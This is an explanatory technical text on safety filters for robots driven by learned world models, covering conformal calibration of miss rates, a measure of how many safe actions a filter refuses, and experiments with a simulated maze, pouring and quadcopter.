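| Switching | 10% | 100% | 5% | 38% |
| Barrier, ordinary classifier | 0% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
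| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 80% |

A barrier filter with the ordinary classifier did no better than switching, so the gain depends on the smooth margin. In a separate test with a fixed unsafe lift, leaving the task policy out of training led to erratic movements and spills in 20% of trials. LatentCBF still stalled in 60% of runs from the third position, partly because it moved the arm into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle. LatentCBF is also less general than the earlier filter, which could supervise any policy without retraining. Its own training includes runs of a particular task policy.

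### Constraints that the sensors do not reveal

Better training cannot supply information that is missing from the robot's observations. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax reached 72 °C. It failed in 17 of 20 trials with only a colour camera, but succeeded in every trial when an infrared camera was added.

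A classifier given only colour images labelled 87% of frames correctly, but mainly because most frames were safe, so accuracy alone would have hidden the problem. The researchers also estimated that colour images remove 22% of the uncertainty about the safety label, while infrared images remove 80%.

They then trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour ones, so that the robot needed the infrared camera only during training. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, colour images still revealed little about the temperature. The filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating but not when lifting was necessary, and it lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared vision.

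In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, so the danger was not visible until it was too late. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. A world model with only a colour camera rated a spill as unlikely for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once in 50 trials.

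Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy used conformal calibration to make both filters more cautious. Each filter then let the full bottle spill in 14% of trials, close to the 12% target. With an empty bottle, where every pour was safe, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. The camera-only filter could not tell a full bottle from an empty one, so it could prevent spills only by refusing most pours.

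## Measuring how many safe actions a filter refuses: a visual maze experiment

In the pouring test by Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, the filter without touch had to refuse any pour with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch could accept anything below 24% and miss spills at the same rate. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study such caution in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They hold the rate of missed dangers fixed, count the safe actions each filter refuses, and measure how much a latent mixes safe and unsafe situations.

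### What conformal calibration guarantees

The filter gives every proposed action a score, which should be higher for more dangerous actions, and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. To choose τ, an engineer collects n hazards (actions known to be unsafe) that were not used in training and scores them. For a permitted miss rate δ, τ is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down.

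Suppose a new hazard comes from the same source as the other n. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and the filter accepts it only if it takes one of the k lowest. Therefore

P(the filter accepts the action, given that it is a hazard) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ δ.

Mootz and colleagues used n = 598 hazards and a miss rate of δ = 2%. This gives δ(n + 1) = 11.98, which rounds down to k = 11, so the bound is 11/599, or 1.8%. A 2% miss rate needs at least 49 hazards, because k would be zero with fewer.

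The argument holds only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Hazards from one episode tend to resemble each other, so Mootz and colleagues took only one from each calibration episode.

The bound holds for any score, however poor, and does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. If the score were a random number, the calibrated filter would refuse about 98% of hazards and 98% of safe actions. The bound is an average over all kinds of hazard, and it applies to one action at a time. If a planner proposes 20 independent hazards and the filter has a 2% chance of missing each, it has a 33% chance of accepting at least one.

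### Cells that mix safe and unsafe actions

A filter that works from a latent must make the same decision in any two states that the encoder maps to the same latent. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs an extreme case with a hidden quantity that never affects the latent. The system remains safe if this quantity starts at zero, because it stays there, but if it starts even slightly above zero, it grows by itself without limit and the system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The latent is identical in both cases and the world model predicts it perfectly, so no monitor that receives only latents and actions can detect the danger.

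If the hidden quantity shrinks instead, a latent filter can still guarantee safety if it adds a margin that covers how much safety varies among states that share a latent. Calculating this margin requires the true state, which a camera-driven robot's logs usually do not contain.

Mootz and colleagues' overlap measure requires only recorded actions labeled safe or unsafe. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so no two recordings share a latent. The researchers therefore group similar latents with a clustering algorithm and sort the actions into bins. Each combination of a latent group and an action bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

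A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions if it accepts no recorded hazard. To prove this, let cell j contain a_j safe actions and b_j hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell in which b_j is at least 1, and with it all a_j safe actions there. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least

(sum of a_j over the cells with b_j ≥ 1) / (sum of a_j over all cells),

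which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the minimum.

For example, suppose a log contains 100 safe actions and 20 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 15 + 5)/100, or 50%. More than half of it comes from cell B, which contains a single hazard. A filter that accepts cell B misses one hazard in 20 and refuses only 20% of the safe actions, so allowing even a small miss rate can greatly reduce the share of safe actions refused.

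The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 100% if all recordings fall into one cell and zero if each has its own cell, so it can be used to compare latents only if they are divided at the same resolution.

### A ball, a maze and a block

The experiment used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with seven open squares, one of which contained a block. The block's position changed at random between episodes. The encoders received the ball's position and velocity, along with two consecutive camera images. Only the images contained information about the block.

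Each action consisted of five short pushes. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked instead. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterward. Like a BRT, this label takes momentum into account, but it considers braking as the only way to escape. An action therefore counted as a hazard even if the ball could still swerve past the block afterward, as long as it could not stop in front of it.

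Mootz and colleagues recorded 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and about 17% of the actions were hazards. They used 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They compared three places where the safety labels can enter a latent filter:

- **Planner latent:** the world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns from its finished latent.
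- **Jointly trained latent:** the world model also learns to predict the safety labels.
- **Safety latent:** a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone, and the world model stays unchanged.

They then trained the same small type of classifier on each latent and calibrated it to a miss rate of 2%. The results on the test episodes, with the overlap measured on the training data, were:

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
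|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

All three filters missed hazards at about the permitted rate, but the one with the safety latent refused only about half as many safe actions as the others. Every filter refused a smaller share of safe actions than its overlap, because a trained classifier can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell. Small differences in overlap did not predict refusals. The jointly trained latent had a slightly lower overlap than the planner latent, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions.

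The planner-latent filter met the overall 2% target while accepting 15% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. This was possible because most hazards involved only the walls. For example, if the block caused a tenth of all hazards, accepting 15% of those and 0.3% of the rest would give an overall rate of 1.8%.

To test whether each latent contained the block's position, Mootz and colleagues created 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair had the same ball, velocity and action, but the block was in a different square, so the action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. The filter with the safety latent made the right decision in both scenes for 86% of the pairs, compared with 10% for the jointly trained latent and 0% for the planner latent. The planner-latent filter stopped the hazard in 484 pairs but also refused the safe action in all of them, and it accepted the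 action in both scenes of the other 116.

### How much of the difference comes from the latent

Mootz and colleagues also trained the classifier directly on the ball's position and velocity, and on the full state, which includes the position of the block. The table shows the share of safe actions each filter refused at four permitted miss rates.

| Input to the classifier | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
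|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity only | 84.0% | 55.6% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
| Full state | 60.0% | 25.9% | 9.2% | 5.0% |
| Planner latent | 66.8% | 30.2% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Jointly trained latent | 64.3% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Safety latent | 28.0% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.4% |

The safety latent cannot contain more information about the danger than the full state, yet its filter refused fewer safe actions at every level shown. The planner latent contains almost nothing about the block, so it should be no more informative than the ball's position and velocity, but it reduced refusals from 56% to 30% at the 2% level. Refusals therefore depend both on what a latent contains and on how easily a small classifier can use it. Mootz and colleagues note that their figures compare the classifiers they trained, not the best possible ones.

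The safety latent loses its advantage at a permitted miss rate of 20%. At that rate, a filter can miss many of the block hazards and still meet its target.

The three designs also differ in more than where the labels enter. The separate encoder was a convolutional network that output 20 numbers, while the other two designs used a transformer that output 192. The jointly trained model was trained only once, with one fixed weight on the safety labels. A higher weight might have made its latent keep information about the block.

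### Running the planner with each filter

In the last test, a planner proposed actions and each filter checked them. An episode ended when the ball reached its goal, touched something or had taken 60 actions. Mootz and colleagues ran 150 episodes with each filter, and the goal was reachable in 109 of them. In the table, the shares of goals reached and episodes stopped are based on these 109 episodes, and the contacts on all 150. "Stopped" means the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything.

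| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The filter cut the share of episodes with a reachable goal that ended in a collision from 28% to about 6%, but most of the prevented collisions became stops rather than successes.

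The ball also hit a wall more often with the safety-latent filter, in nine of 150 episodes, compared with one or two for the planner latent and none for the jointly trained latent. This may be partly because the other filters stopped the ball in most episodes, which left it fewer chances to hit anything. Choosing a filter by total contacts alone would favor the jointly trained latent, which reached fewer than half as many goals as the safety latent.

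The planner test used a slightly different safety-latent filter from the earlier comparison. Its classifier was trained together with the encoder and refused 19% of safe test actions, compared with 16% for the earlier one.

### Hazards proposed by a planner

The calibration hazards came from random actions, and Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to actions that a planner proposes. A planner pushes the ball toward a goal, so the ball reaches different states than it does under random pushes. The planner also holds one push for all five steps, whereas a recorded action can combine five different pushes. When the filter refuses a proposal, the ball brakes and the planner tries again, so the planner has repeated chances to find a hazard that the filter accepts.

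The wall contacts are not enough to determine whether the miss rate rose above 2%, because the paper does not report how many hazards the planner proposed per episode. Contacts occurred in about 6% of episodes. A 2% miss rate would produce this result if the planner proposed three independent hazards per episode. If it proposed only one, the miss rate would have to be about 6%.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example that a filter can invalidate its own calibration. A position x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that a control u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. During calibration, u is always −0.3, which in reality moves x away from the limit, so every run is safe. The 90% quantile of the model's error in these runs is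 about 1.34.

A barrier filter with this error margin requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x. The model predicts that such a control moves x safely upward, but it actually drives x below zero within a second from every starting point between 0 and 1. Few engineers would use a model that gets the direction of the control's effect wrong, but the example shows that a bound calibrated only on safe runs can produce a filter that always fails.

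Their remedy is to recalibrate in rounds. After each round, the engineer measures the error quantile q under the current filter and chooses a new margin r′ that satisfies

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where r is the current margin and κ limits how much the error can change when the margin changes by one unit. With r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.2, the new margin is 1.25. The extra 0.05 covers the effect of the update itself. The calculated κ can grow exponentially with the length of a run, which makes the method conservative for long tasks. The approach extends *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), which addresses the same circular problem for a robot whose behaviour affects its surroundings.

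A simpler step is to collect the calibration data with the filter already running. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this and takes one random state from each run. In the maze, researchers could run the planner with a filter, label the planner's proposals in the simulator and use the hazardous ones to calibrate a new threshold. That threshold would again change which states the ball visits, but the data would match the filter's use much better than data from random actions does.

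### Adapting the threshold during operation

Other methods adjust the filter while the robot works. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the safety value predicted for an action with an updated estimate after the next observation. If the value has fallen by more than the current allowance, the step counts as an error. The allowance is a quantile of past shortfalls, and its level α_t changes after every step:

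α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t leads to a larger allowance and earlier intervention. With a target α of 20% and λ = 0.05, an error lowers α_t by 0.04 and a correct step raises it by 0.01, so the two balance when one step in five is an error.

The long-run error rate approaches α without any assumption about where the data come from, so the result holds for any planner. With these settings, though, the error rate after T steps can differ from 20% by up to 17/T, which is 28 percentage points after 60 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The method counts errors by comparing the value network only with its own later estimates, so the error rate is not a failure rate.

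Huriot and colleagues tested the method, ACoFi, on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals using camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with a negative safety value | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 20% | 36 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 10% | 20 | 0.80 |

ACoFi led to far fewer unsafe steps than a fixed threshold, but the learned value function itself determined which steps counted as unsafe. Both kinds of filter also reduced the number of goals the car reached by about four fifths or more.

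*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows how a filter that checks its own consistency can miss a danger. A simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps because the value network's estimates still agreed with each other, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the world model's predicted latent and the latent the encoder computes from the next image. Their filter then uses the lowest safety value within a radius that grows with this distance.

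One test replayed recordings of a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. With camera images delayed by ten steps, the filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best alternative. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with about 18 for the alternatives.

This method would probably not help with the planner latent in the maze experiment. The encoder leaves out the block, so the predicted and observed latents would agree until the ball hit it. Recalibration can make a filter that uses this latent refuse more actions, but it cannot make the filter recognise the block.

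### Calibrating with 25 stopped runs

The maze simulator supplied hundreds of labelled hazards, but a person watching a robot may provide only a few dozen. Feldman and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, record the state in which the person stops each unsafe run. They calculate the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour among the others, and use one of the largest of these distances as a radius. The system raises a warning when the robot comes within this radius of any recorded state.

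With 25 unsafe states and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the radius is the 24th smallest distance. The same states serve as both examples and calibration data, so none have to be set aside. The lowest miss rate that 25 states can support is 1/26, or 3.8%. In a refined version, the score also uses the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms.

The choice of representation also affected false alarms for a simulated quadcopter that flew by camera. Feldman and colleagues compared several ways of compressing its images. All kept the miss rate within the permitted limit, but a simple statistical compression fitted to the task raised fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model.

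They also tested what happens when the calibration data lack a kind of failure. The quadcopter could collide with obstacles on either side of a room. When a quarter of the calibration runs started on one side and the rest on the other, the miss rate stayed near the permitted 5%, however the test flights were split between the two sides. When all the calibration runs started on one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started on the other. According to their bound, if a tenth of future failures are of a kind missing from the calibration data, the miss rate could rise from 5% to as much as 23%.

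Using the warnings to change the robot's behaviour causes the same circular problem as in the barrier example. A controller that did not know about the obstacles crashed in 52% of simulated flights. When Feldman and colleagues made it avoid the learned unsafe region, it still crashed in 32%, mostly at the corners of obstacles, which the region did not cover. They then left the controller unchanged until its planned path entered the region, and only then switched to a backup that steered toward an earlier safe flight. This kept the states before each warning similar to those in the calibration data, and crashes fell to 14%.
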